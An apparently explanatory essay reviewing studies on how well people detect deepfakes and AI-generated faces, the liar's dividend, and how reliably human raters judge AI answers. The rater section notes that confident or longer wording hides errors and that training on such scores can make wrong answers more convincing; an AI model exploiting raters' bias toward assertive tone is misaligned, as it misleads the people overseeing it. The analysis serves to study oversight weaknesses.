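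In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about or watched real incidents in which politicians had made insensitive or embarrassing statements. Some then read an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed how much false information was circulating and how hard it was to know what was true. In another, the politician accused opponents of a smear and appealed to supporters.

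Schiff and colleagues found that false denials won politicians more support than an apology or silence when the evidence was a written report, but were largely ineffective against video. The benefit appeared across the political spectrum, including among opponents, which doesn't fit the explanation that denials work only because supporters want to believe them.

A false denial can also persuade a viewer who has no loyalties and reasons well. Suppose the viewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a clip is fake. Suppose also that politicians shown in fakes always deny them, and that half of those shown in genuine clips falsely deny them too. By Bayes' rule, a denial should raise the viewer's estimate to 57%. If every politician shown in a genuine clip denied it, the estimate should stay at 40%. In this example, a false denial therefore works only because other politicians are fairly honest,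 and it could become less effective as false denials become common.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, found that a denial can also work against video. They showed a German sample of 182 people a genuine clip of an American state politician with slurred speech, either a Republican from Texas or a Democrat from Connecticut. Participants read that the politician had allegedly been drunk, then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

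Participants rated both politicians' leadership ability at about 3.0 on a seven-point scale after an apology. After a deepfake claim, they rated the Republican at 4.4 and the Democrat at 4.1. They were also more inclined to think the video was manipulated, though they were far from certain. On a scale where 4 meant "undecided", the average rose from 4.1 to 5.2 for the Republican's clip and from 3.3 to 4.1 for the Democrat's.

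The participants could not vote for either politician and were mostly unfamiliar with them, so party loyalty can hardly explain this dividend. Doubts about the video may not be the main explanation either. In the statistical model, the belief that the clip was manipulated accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings, or about 16%. Apologising for being drunk at work also confirms that it happened, which could lower the ratings by itself. Without a group who saw no response, the experiment can't show how much the denial helped and how much the apology hurt.

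That also limits how far the study contradicts Schiff and colleagues, who compared denials of video evidence with silence. A denial could easily work better than an apology but no better than saying nothing. Grohmann and colleagues suggest that familiarity may also have contributed to the difference, because participants in the earlier experiments found half of the videos somewhat familiar, and people are more likely to believe what they have seen before. Public awareness of deepfakes may have grown between the studies too. If people have become more suspicious of genuine recordings, as results from the online listening game may suggest, they could be more likely to believe false denials.

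The existence of deepfakes could help a liar even when no particular fake is convincing. Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media* describes an experiment with a fake video in which Obama appears to insult Trump. People who saw a deceptive version were no more likely to believe Obama had said it than people who saw a version that revealed the trick, but they were much more likely to be unsure. That uncertainty may be enough for a politician to escape blame, because voters who can't decide whether a recording is real may give the politician the benefit of the doubt.

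### Harm from fakes that viewers recognise

PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even when viewers realised the videos were fake. Voice actors imitated the politicians, and the images had minor glitches. The researchers recommend testing subtler fakes during real campaigns, when voters would also see competing news coverage.

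Some of this harm may come from remaining doubt. A viewer who is 80% sure a clip is fake may answer "fake" and still see a one-in-five chance that the politician said the words. A fake can also remind viewers of criticisms they already believe, or link a politician with a repellent statement that viewers remember later. In these cases, labelling the clip as fake might not undo the damage.

The harm may be small and may not be specific to deepfakes. In their other experiment, Barari and colleagues showed participants an invented scandal about the Democratic politician Elizabeth Warren. It convinced 42% of those who saw it as a deepfake video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text. The video made opinions of Warren more negative, but not significantly more than the fake audio, the fake text or an ordinary campaign attack ad did.

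## Do people know when they are wrong, and can they improve?

Most people overestimate how well they can detect synthetic media. Brief training can make them better at it, but researchers have seldom checked whether the training also helps with fakes from generators it did not cover.

### Confidence

In an experiment by Köbis and colleagues (2021), people judged 16 videos of about ten seconds each. They were right 57.6% of the time but overestimated their performance, according to Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*. An unbiased judge with that score would have a d' of about 0.4, but these viewers leaned towards "authentic". *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* reports that they accepted high-quality deepfakes as genuine about as often as viewers recognise real recordings, which is 60 to 75% of the time.

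Plohl and colleagues add that the people who do worst overestimate themselves most. Luck may explain part of this pattern. If someone's true accuracy is 57.6%, their score on a 16-clip test will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. People who score low through bad luck, but rate their own skill as highly as others rate theirs, will look especially overconfident.

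People remain confident that they can spot AI faces even when the fakes have no obvious flaws. Homeland Security News Wire's *People Are Overconfident About Spotting AI Faces* describes a study in which researchers screened out visibly flawed images and tested 89 people with ordinary face-recognition ability and 36 super-recognisers. The ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance, and the super-recognisers only slightly better than that, yet participants were consistently confident. Researcher Amy Dawel suggests that many people judge AI faces by what ChatGPT or DALL·E produces, which is less realistic than the output of the most advanced face generators.

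People can be overconfident overall and still feel less sure about the items they get wrong. *Looks real, feels fake* (2024) tested this with 128 Americans, who watched short interviews with famous actors. They were less confident when they mistook a deepfake for an authentic clip than when they correctly accepted an authentic one, so they seem to have noticed something odd about the fakes they accepted. Asking them outright whether a clip was a deepfake made them more accurate on deepfakes but less accurate on authentic clips, which looks more like a greater readiness to call clips fake than an improvement in telling the two apart.

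In *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (2021), which preceded the experiments on political speeches, Groh, Epstein and colleagues asked participants to rate each video on a scale from certainly authentic to certainly a deepfake. Here too, answers given with medium or high confidence were much more accurate than hesitant ones.

Signal detection theory suggests when confidence should track accuracy. People tend to feel surest about an item when their impression of how fake it looks is far from their cut-off for calling it fake. Suppose half the items are fake, the cut-off is neutral, and one item falls 1.5 standard deviations past it, on the "fake" side. For a viewer with a d' of 1, the chance that the item is fake is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or 82%, compared with 55% for an item only 0.2 standard deviations past the cut-off. For a viewer with a d' of −0.5, the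 chances are 32% and 48%. Viewers who read the cues backwards will therefore be wrong most often when they feel most certain, which makes confidence a particularly poor guide to accuracy on generated faces.

### Practice, feedback and advice

In experiments that tried to improve detection with feedback or other strategies, pooled accuracy was 65.14% in Diel and colleagues' meta-analysis (95% interval 55.21% to 74.46%) and 62.2% in Stockner and colleagues'. Diel and colleagues' interval is above chance but overlaps with the one for unaided viewers. The uncertainty over what their figures measure also matters more here, because if they give the share of fakes caught, people could have raised them just by answering "fake" more often.

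Practice can make people more inclined to call videos fake without improving their overall accuracy. This happened in the second of Groh and colleagues' two experiments, in which recruited participants watched 20 videos. By the last video, they were about 18% better on deepfakes and 18% worse on real clips. In the first experiment, giving randomly chosen participants extra time for reflection made no significant difference. Mood may also affect how readily people call videos fake. In the second experiment, an exercise designed to make people angry lowered their accuracy on real videos by 5.2 percentage points but did not significantly change their accuracy on deepfakes.

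Written advice does little by itself. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which text-only checklists of visual flaws, without examples or feedback, did not significantly improve detection. It also cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which training with generated faces raised accuracy on fakes by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5.

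### Learning to see flaws

Gray and colleagues tested a five-minute lesson on new groups of super-recognisers and ordinary participants. The lesson pointed out flaws in six AI-generated faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. Participants then judged ten practice faces, with feedback after each one, and saw the six examples again. None of these faces appeared in the test. The false alarm rates below are estimates from each group's average d' and c, and the scores on pairs come from separate participants.

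| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate (estimated) | d' | c | Correct on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 | +0.32 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 | −0.02 | 64% |
| Ordinary participants, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 | +0.34 | 42% |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 | 48% |

Both sensitivity and lean changed after training. For ordinary participants, the change in lean accounts for about 60% of the rise in hits, and they probably also called more real faces fake. They no longer judged AI faces to be more real than real ones, but they still could not tell the two apart. Super-recognisers made a useful gain in skill, with little or no increase in false alarms. Scores on the pair task support the conclusion that sensitivity rose, because a lean towards "fake" cannot raise them.

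The lesson helped both groups by a similar amount. Gray and colleagues infer that super-recognisers' advantage comes from something other than spotting flaws, since people who already relied on flaws should have had less to learn. The advantage may be specific to still images of faces, because an earlier study they cite found that super-recognisers were no better than other people at detecting deepfake videos.

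This kind of training works only when the images contain flaws. Gray and colleagues note that earlier training with morphed passport-style photographs succeeded only if the flaws were obvious. All the AI faces in their own study came from StyleGAN3, so looking for a middle tooth may not help with newer generators, which seldom get teeth wrong.

### Learning to read the whole face

If people misread a real difference between generated and genuine faces, teaching them to read it correctly could help more than giving them a list of flaws to look for. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tried this with 45 participants at the Australian National University. They directed participants to general qualities of a face without explaining how to use them. Rambler's *Психологи научили людей идеально отличать настоящие лица от нарисованных ИИ*, a Russian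 news report, lists six qualities: distinctiveness, memorability, proportion, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Participants judged whether each face was real and then learned the answer.

Every participant improved on faces that had not appeared in training, and average accuracy nearly doubled, from 41.4% to 81.1% according to Rambler. If these figures describe overall accuracy on an even mix of real and AI faces, d' rose from about −0.4 to 1.8, several times the gain of ordinary participants in Gray and colleagues' study. Participants must also have learned more than to reverse their old answers, since that would have raised accuracy only to 58.6%.

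Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after training, as the theory predicts for people who start below chance. A control group that took the test twice without training ruled out practice as the cause of the improvement. Dawel and colleagues also replicated the result online.

Another programme, DISCERN-AI, combines instruction about useful features with practice on examples. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* reports four experiments with 661 participants. People performed below chance on StyleGAN2 faces before training or after a control task, but above chance after DISCERN-AI, and still did so 20 days later. The delayed test is better evidence of a lasting gain than a test given straight after the lesson.

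In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the lead researcher argues that fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. Dawel and colleagues therefore suggest that general qualities, such as symmetry, could remain useful for longer, because generative AI tends to produce typical faces. That hope is reasonable, but they trained and tested people on StyleGAN faces and do not yet know whether the skill transfers to other kinds of synthetic image. Developers could presumably make less average faces, and people trained to distrust symmetry might then reject attractive real people while accepting the fakes.

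### Training with varied scenes

Kamali and colleagues studied training that went beyond portraits. In 2024, an expert gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute online lesson with 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones. The lesson covered distorted bodies, overly cinematic style, objects that could not work, impossible shadows and reflections, and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The analysts judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 after. Half saw one set first and half saw the other first, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the result.

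Accuracy rose by 9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 15.4) from 72%. For an unbiased judge, that would mean an increase in d' from about 1.2 to 1.8. Most of the gain came from real images, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, so the analysts had not simply become more suspicious. One reason may be that the lesson also taught them to look for things that generators usually cannot produce, which gave them grounds for accepting an image as real. It warned them not to rely on any single clue.

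The estimate for real images is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.7 to 27.7 points. Every analyst received the lesson, so the experiment can't separate the lesson's effect from the effect of having already judged 40 images. The lesson and the test both used images from diffusion models such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, so the result shows that training can work with varied scenes, but not how well it would work with a new type of generator.

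### When a majority helps

Combining several people's verdicts can improve accuracy without teaching anyone anything. Suppose three judges are each right with probability p and make their errors independently. The majority is right if all three are right, with probability p³, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways, each with probability p²(1 − p):

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

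If p is 0.70, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or about 0.78. If p is 0.40, it gives 0.064 + 0.288, or about 0.35. Voting therefore raises accuracy when individual judges do better than chance and lowers it when they do worse. With 11 judges the figures become 0.92 and 0.25, so adding judges widens the gap.

In practice p, the chance that one person is right, varies from item to item. Imagine that each person is right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the clips and 40% of the time on the rest, for an average of 70%. Three independent judges deciding by majority would be right about 76% of the time. A very large crowd would get all of the first group right and all of the second group wrong, scoring 75%. As a crowd grows, its accuracy approaches the share of items that most people judge correctly.

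Groh and colleagues' two experiments, with 15,016 participants in total, show such a limit. In the second, recruited individuals were right about 66% of the time on a set of 50 videos, while their averaged answers were right on 76%. On average, more than a hundred of them judged each video. If their errors had been independent and every video equally hard, the group would have been right more than 99% of the time. Among volunteers who found the website themselves and judged at least ten videos, individuals were right 72% of the time and the group 86%.

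The leading deepfake detection model of the time scored 80% on the same videos. The crowd was right on eight videos that the model got wrong or could not classify, and there were only two that neither got right. One was extremely blurry, and the other showed an actress from a low angle with glare on her glasses.

### Seeing a detector's verdict

After each answer, Groh and colleagues showed participants a model's estimate of how likely the video was to be a deepfake and let them change their answer. Recruited participants' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but they would have done better on these videos by always deferring to the model, which was 80% accurate.

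But deferring can go badly wrong. On the ten videos where the model was wrong or undecided, its estimates made people slightly less accurate on average. For one blurry deepfake, the model put the chance of a fake at 28% and accuracy fell by 18%. The model did worse still on deepfakes of two political leaders:

| Deepfake | Model's estimate that it was fake | Participants correct before | Participants correct after |
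|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong-un | 2% | 56% | 34% |
| Vladimir Putin | 8% | 70% | 55% |

Groh and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to recognise face swaps and failed on lip-synced clips. People could also consider whether these leaders speak English or would say such things, but many still deferred to the model's confident predictions. Detectors trained on older fakes have since done poorly on clips from newer generators, so a viewer who trusts one today may often be misled in the same way.

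### A community that looks things up

Users of Reddit's r/RealOrAI post images and videos and discuss whether they are AI-generated. Some submitters already know the answer and challenge others to guess. After 12 hours, a bot publishes the community's overall estimate, along with the answer if the submitter has supplied it. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, Elmas (2026) compared the community's estimate with the submitter's answer for 285 posts and found that the community was right on 72.3%.

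The community caught 80% of the AI-generated items and wrongly flagged 33% of the real ones, for a d' of about 1.3 and a criterion of −0.2. It became more suspicious over the year studied. The odds that it would call a real item AI-generated rose by about 16% a month, but it also caught more of the fakes, so its ability to tell the two apart did not clearly improve or worsen. The detailed results show no significant decline in accuracy, although Elmas says in the introduction that accuracy declined.

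Individual comments that gave a reason were right 66% of the time. On the 20 posts with exactly three such comments, the majority was right on only nine (45%), and nine of its eleven errors were real items that it called AI-generated. The formula gives a similar result when individual judges are right less than half the time, and a shared suspicion of AI can produce a two-to-one majority against a genuine photograph. But the sample is small, and a majority with a true accuracy of 65% would still get nine or fewer of the 20 right about 5% of the time. On the 27 posts with four or more such comments, the majority was right on 85%.

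Longer discussions are also more likely to include someone who has traced the item to its source. Only 3.9% of reasoned comments cited outside evidence such as a reverse image search, but 20.6% of the bot's summaries of whole discussions did. Pooling alone could produce that increase, because if six people comment and each has a 3.9% chance of citing such evidence, at least one will do so about 21% of the time. But by the same calculation, about 75% of summaries should mention whether the scene was plausible, and only 22.7% did. The summaries therefore seem to keep evidence about sources while dropping much of the rest.

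Commenters who had traced an item were more likely to conclude that it was real, so tracing is a useful check on the community's suspicion. The figures probably understate how willing people are to trace items, because the rules of the guessing posts forbid giving away the answer, and a link to the original would often do that.

### Warnings, labels and sources

In Lewis and colleagues' experiment with Tom Cruise clips, people who received a general warning that fakes might be present usually failed to pick out the deepfake. The researchers conclude that warnings don't enable people to look closer and see the flaws for themselves.

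A label on an item gives viewers information they could not get by looking, if they trust whoever applied it. Research reviewed by Kamali and colleagues found that labels can reduce sharing and correct false beliefs, depending on the label's source and wording. Lewis and colleagues warn that people may dismiss labels as politically biased, especially when a label contradicts something they want to believe.

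Developers can also mark synthetic media when they create it. SynthID embeds a watermark in the content, and C2PA content credentials attach a record of its origin. Elmas notes that both depend on wide adoption and that social media platforms often strip the attached record. Elmas also cites research in which attackers with full knowledge of a fingerprinting system removed or forged its marks in more than 80% of cases. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that an item is genuine.

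Checking where an item came from does not depend on image quality, because a better generator does not give a fake a genuine history. If a source check had a d' of 2, adding an independent visual impression with a d' of 0.5 would raise the combined d' only to about 2.06 (the square root of 2² + 0.5²).

However, people do not always search well. Kamali and colleagues cite a study that found searching online to verify misinformation could make people more likely to believe it, perhaps because a search can return other pages that repeat the claim. They also cite an evaluation that found Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' ability to tell true from false by 26.5%, but the improvement did not last.

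Sometimes the best way to check a picture is to go and look at the place it shows. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI-generated picture of severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, halted trains until it had carried out safety inspections, delaying 32 services.

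## How reliably do raters judge whether an AI answer is correct?

People who judge an AI system's answer only from its wording do slightly better than guessing. They do much better when they have a correct answer to compare it with, but even teams of experts miss many errors. The evidence on media detection predicts some of this, especially people's reliance on style. It can't be used to estimate raters' accuracy, because raters judge whether an answer is correct, which they can often check, rather than whether media is synthetic.

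### From spotting fakes to spotting mistakes

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave people a task much like media detection. In their first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions, mostly without expertise in the subject. Others judged answers to trivia questions and were told not to look anything up. The researchers also recorded each model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), which participants never saw.

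The table gives the AUC, which here measures how well confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance level). The d' values are calculated from the AUC under the usual assumptions.

| Model and questions | Model's accuracy | People's AUC | People's d' | AUC of model's confidence | d' of model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.589 | 0.32 | 0.751 | 0.96 |
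| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.602 | 0.37 | 0.746 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 0.592 | 0.33 | 0.781 | 1.10 |

An unbiased judge with the participants' d' would assess about 56 or 57% of single answers correctly, roughly the same as the pooled 56% for generated media. This does not mean that one ability underlies both tasks, because different people took part, and Ivory and colleagues found that even skill with faces and skill with voices were only weakly related.

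Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. Some of this may be because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the set probably contained more hard questions than usual. Someone who expected the model's ordinary performance would then seem overconfident in it. The AUC does not have this problem, because it depends only on how people ranked the answers.

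In the multiple-choice experiments, participants then answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time. That was better than picking at random from the other three options, which would have been right about 20% of the time, but worse than keeping the model's answer, which would have been right 39% of the time.

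How well people detect synthetic media is only a limited guide to how well they rate AI answers, for two reasons. Detection means judging whether an AI made something, while raters already know that an AI wrote the answer and must judge whether it is correct. Raters can also look up a date, run a program or compare two answers that contradict each other. If they see the program crash, they don't have to judge whether its code looks professional. These checks could make raters far more accurate than people who judge a video by eye, if raters have the time and inclination to use them.

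### What agreement reveals about accuracy

Developers often have no trusted label to check raters' judgments of an answer against, so they report how often raters agree. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, whose training data came from a team of about 40 contractors. These contractors agreed with one another on which of two responses was better 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had produced none of the training data and had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

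Suppose that one of two responses really is better, and that two raters each identify it with probability p, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, A, is:

A = p² + (1 − p)²

If the raters are right more often than not, this gives:

p = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)]

Agreement of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 77.3% implies about 87%. These estimates assume that raters are right more than half the time, because two raters who were each right only 16% of the time would also agree 73% of the time.

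The formula assumes that every comparison is equally hard, but some are obvious and others are close to a toss-up. If raters were always right on 46% of comparisons and guessed on the other 54%, their agreement and their accuracy would both be 73%. For a large team that makes independent errors, 84% is therefore about the highest average accuracy that 73% agreement allows.

Shared mistakes reduce accuracy further without reducing agreement. Data from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) show why these mistakes are hard to notice. Labelers agreed on which summary was better 72% of the time, which implies 83% accuracy by the formula. If researchers were equally accurate and everyone's errors were independent, the majority choice of three labelers should match a researcher's choice about 78% of the time. It actually matched 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeler.

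These agreement rates are consistent with 83% accuracy, but also with a lower figure. Suppose that on a tenth of the comparisons, some appealing feature of the worse summary misled both labelers and researchers, so that they chose it 83% of the time. Accuracy would fall to about 77%, but every rate of agreement would stay the same, including the majority's. The agreement data can't distinguish these cases, so someone would have to check the summaries against the original texts.

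The researchers themselves agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion may help because one person points out a mistake that another overlooked. It may also lead people to defer to a confident colleague, which would increase agreement without making them right more often.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) notes that many pairs of similar outputs have no unambiguous ground truth, and that labelers often disagree about them even when they understand the task in the same way and try to be consistent. Low agreement on such pairs is not evidence that the raters are poor.

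### Correcting for chance

Two raters can agree often simply because both approve nearly everything. Cohen's kappa allows for this by comparing their agreement, A, with the agreement they would reach by chance, E:

κ = (A − E)/(1 − E)

If the raters approve shares a and b of the answers, then E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). A kappa of zero means they agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree. Three invented pairs of raters show what kappa can and can't reveal:

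| How the two raters judge | Share each approves | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They weigh each answer separately | 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| They approve most answers, at random | 90% | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| Both approve every answer with a confident tone and no others | 50% | 100% | 50% | 1 |

The raters who approve answers at random agree 82% of the time, but their kappa is near zero. The raters who go by tone get a perfect kappa even if half the confident answers are wrong, because kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for agreement based on a shared misleading cue.

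In the InstructGPT comparisons, chance agreement is 50% if the order of the responses is arbitrary. Kappa is then about 0.45 for the raters who supplied the training data and about 0.55 for the separate group.

### When raters agree

Raters agree most when the task leaves little to interpret. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, paid master's students in science and technology to judge whether a language model had solved mathematics problems correctly, and gave them a reference answer for each problem. On three sets of 1,000 solutions, the students' judgments matched those of another model, GPT-4o mini, in 90.9%, 94.8% and 93.4% of cases. About half the solutions were correct, so these figures imply a kappa of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

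This measures agreement between people and a model, so it is only indirect evidence of the students' accuracy. They were probably accurate, because they mainly had to compare a solution with a known answer. The result does not show how many mistakes they would have found without one, as raters must do when no reference answer exists.

Raters can agree closely when answers differ widely in quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine annotators scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and the average correlation between pairs of annotators was 0.967. The responses came from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and half were no longer than 77 characters. Many were probably easy to rank because they were obviously bad. Comparing two polished answers from current systems is harder.

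Tiwari also tested two small language models as judges. One of them, LLaMA-3-8B, was highly consistent, giving exactly the same score on all three attempts for 97.3% of responses, but its scores correlated only weakly (0.275) with the average human score.

Agreement was much lower when people had to find and mark errors in a text. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, recruited 124 crowdworkers to check short machine-written hotel highlights against the hotels' descriptions. Two groups of workers marked the same highlights, and the researchers measured the groups' agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 if all their marks match and 0 if none do. The score was 0.28 to 0.34 when any overlap between marked passages counted as a match, and 0.11 to 0.20 when the type of error also had to be the same.

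These scores look especially low next to agreement percentages because F1 gives no credit for text that both groups correctly left unmarked. They also include answers from inattentive workers. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, one of which included the false claim that a Dubai hotel had a view across the Hudson River.

The workers often marked errors that weren't there. Specialists examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32 of them. If that sample was typical and the two groups rarely made the same false marks, they could have matched at most about 47% of each other's marks, even if both had found every real error. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that when workers couldn't quickly find a fact from the summary in a long description, they assumed it was made up. The instructions encouraged workers to use the search function, which would have settled many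 of these cases in seconds.

### Confident wording hides errors

In other tasks, raters overlook most errors, particularly in answers that sound confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of about 60 answers per style themselves.

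The next table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding the model's refusals. The last column shows the largest share of errors the crowd could have caught, assuming that the researchers were right and that every error the crowd marked was real.

| Style of answer | Errors found by crowd | Errors found by researchers | Most the crowd could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
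| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

The crowd found about three times as many errors in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, whereas the researchers found half as many in cautious answers as in authoritative ones. The researchers' difference could be due to chance, since the samples were small, and cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. But the researchers found no sign that authoritative answers were more accurate, so the crowd had little reason to trust them more. Complex vocabulary affected the crowd's factual judgments much less.

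The researchers are an imperfect standard, because they knew what they hoped to find. Even so, the crowd's overall rate could be right only if most of the errors the researchers reported in the sample were not real errors.

The instructions told the crowd workers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. But they were paid £0.60 for each pair of answers, at a median rate of over £13 an hour, so a typical worker probably spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time, they had to read the request and both answers, look for seven kinds of error in each answer, and rate each answer's overall quality. Few could have researched every claim, and judging an answer by its tone is faster.

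The crowdworkers' agreement with one another did little to reveal the problem. In an earlier part of the study, their judgments of factual errors scored 0.64 on Gwet's AC1, a level of agreement that Hosking and colleagues describe as good. Like kappa, AC1 corrects for agreement by chance, but it corrects less when one verdict is rare. Two people who each marked a random 16% of answers as wrong would also score about 0.64, although their expected kappa would be zero.

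People's overall impression of an answer also affects how they judge its facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers that belonged to a different request. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but were also more likely to mark them as factually wrong or self-contradictory. An answer about the wrong topic can still be true and coherent, so the workers probably decided these answers were bad and then marked them down on other criteria too.

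Asking for a single overall score makes factual errors even less visible. When a separate group rated answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards, refusals to answer lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. More assertive answers also received higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The influence may run in both directions, since a good answer can make its writer seem more assured. Developers who train models on such scores may reward an assertive tone along with quality, and Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

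### Longer answers win trust

Length can also make an answer more persuasive without making it easier to judge. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues gave 179 people explanations that varied in length and expressed confidence. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence.

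People trusted answers with long explanations more than those with short ones, and trusted the briefest version least. But long explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the briefest version, and the statistical test favoured no difference. In signal detection terms, the extra words made people more willing to approve an answer but left d' about the same.

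The researchers had the model choose an answer first and then explain it, so it gave reasons for its wrong answers as well as its correct ones. Its explanations were therefore a weaker reason to trust its answers than a person's explanation usually is. Readers who didn't know the subject had little chance of telling which reasons were sound.

Statements such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence in the model's answers, as they should. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own confidence, to estimate what would happen if models always expressed their uncertainty. In these cases, people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers to the questions did not become more accurate because they still lacked the knowledge to correct the model.

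Preferring longer answers is not always a mistake, because a longer answer may be more complete. Hosking and colleagues found that people rated longer answers more highly until the answers became repetitive. The preference also varies in strength. In Tiwari's study, the correlation between length and human scores was only 0.16.

Even a modest preference for longer answers could affect public rankings such as Chatbot Arena, which compares models by people's choices between pairs of answers. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but one writes longer answers, and voters' preference for length adds 0.3 to the difference between the models' scores. By the usual formula, the wordier model would win 1/(1 + e^−0.3), or about 57%, of the votes. Collecting more votes would make the estimate of that advantage more precise but wouldn't remove the advantage. The operators could estimate the effect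 of length and subtract it, but if longer answers are sometimes better, they would also subtract some real quality.

### Errors that expert reviewers leave behind

Experts with time to study a problem should do better than hurried crowdworkers, and benchmarks can show how much better. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems, and its gold labels are supposed to be correct. In SWE-bench, a system receives a description of a real software fault and tries to fix it. The solution counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests.

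OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Each developer first had to pass a qualifying test. Three developers examined each problem, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them reported a serious flaw. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the problems and chose 500 of the rest for the new benchmark.

Many flawed problems remained in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that rejected correct solutions. One problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", which its description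 never mentioned. Another problem's description covered one fault, but its tests covered three.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems audited. The auditors chose problems that a strong model often failed, and a flawed test is one reason for failure, so the rate for the whole benchmark may differ. If the auditors were right, at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, are flawed, and some of the 362 they didn't audit may be too. A model can pass an unfair test if it saw the original solution in training, and OpenAI found signs that this had happened.

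Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, had earlier made a lower estimate, that 5 to 10% of the whole benchmark was flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 problems that five leading systems had all failed, and judged 14 invalid. They worked from a different selection of problems, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about how much a programmer should infer from a vague description. Some of the developers in 2024 may have noticed the same flaws as the later auditors but considered them minor.

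The original screening probably still removed most of the flawed problems. The developers kept about 539 of the 1,699 problems and rejected about 1,160. If 16% of the ones they kept were flawed, about 88 bad problems got through. The screening then caught 93% of the bad problems if all the rejected ones were flawed, and 87% if only half were. Both figures are probably too high, because 16% is a minimum. Even a fairly effective review can leave many errors behind when a large share of the original items are bad.

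If three developers judged the problems independently and together caught 87 to 93% of the flawed ones, each would have caught only about half to three-fifths alone. This kind of flaw is hard to recognise because the reviewer has to imagine valid solutions that nobody has written yet and work out whether the tests would accept them.

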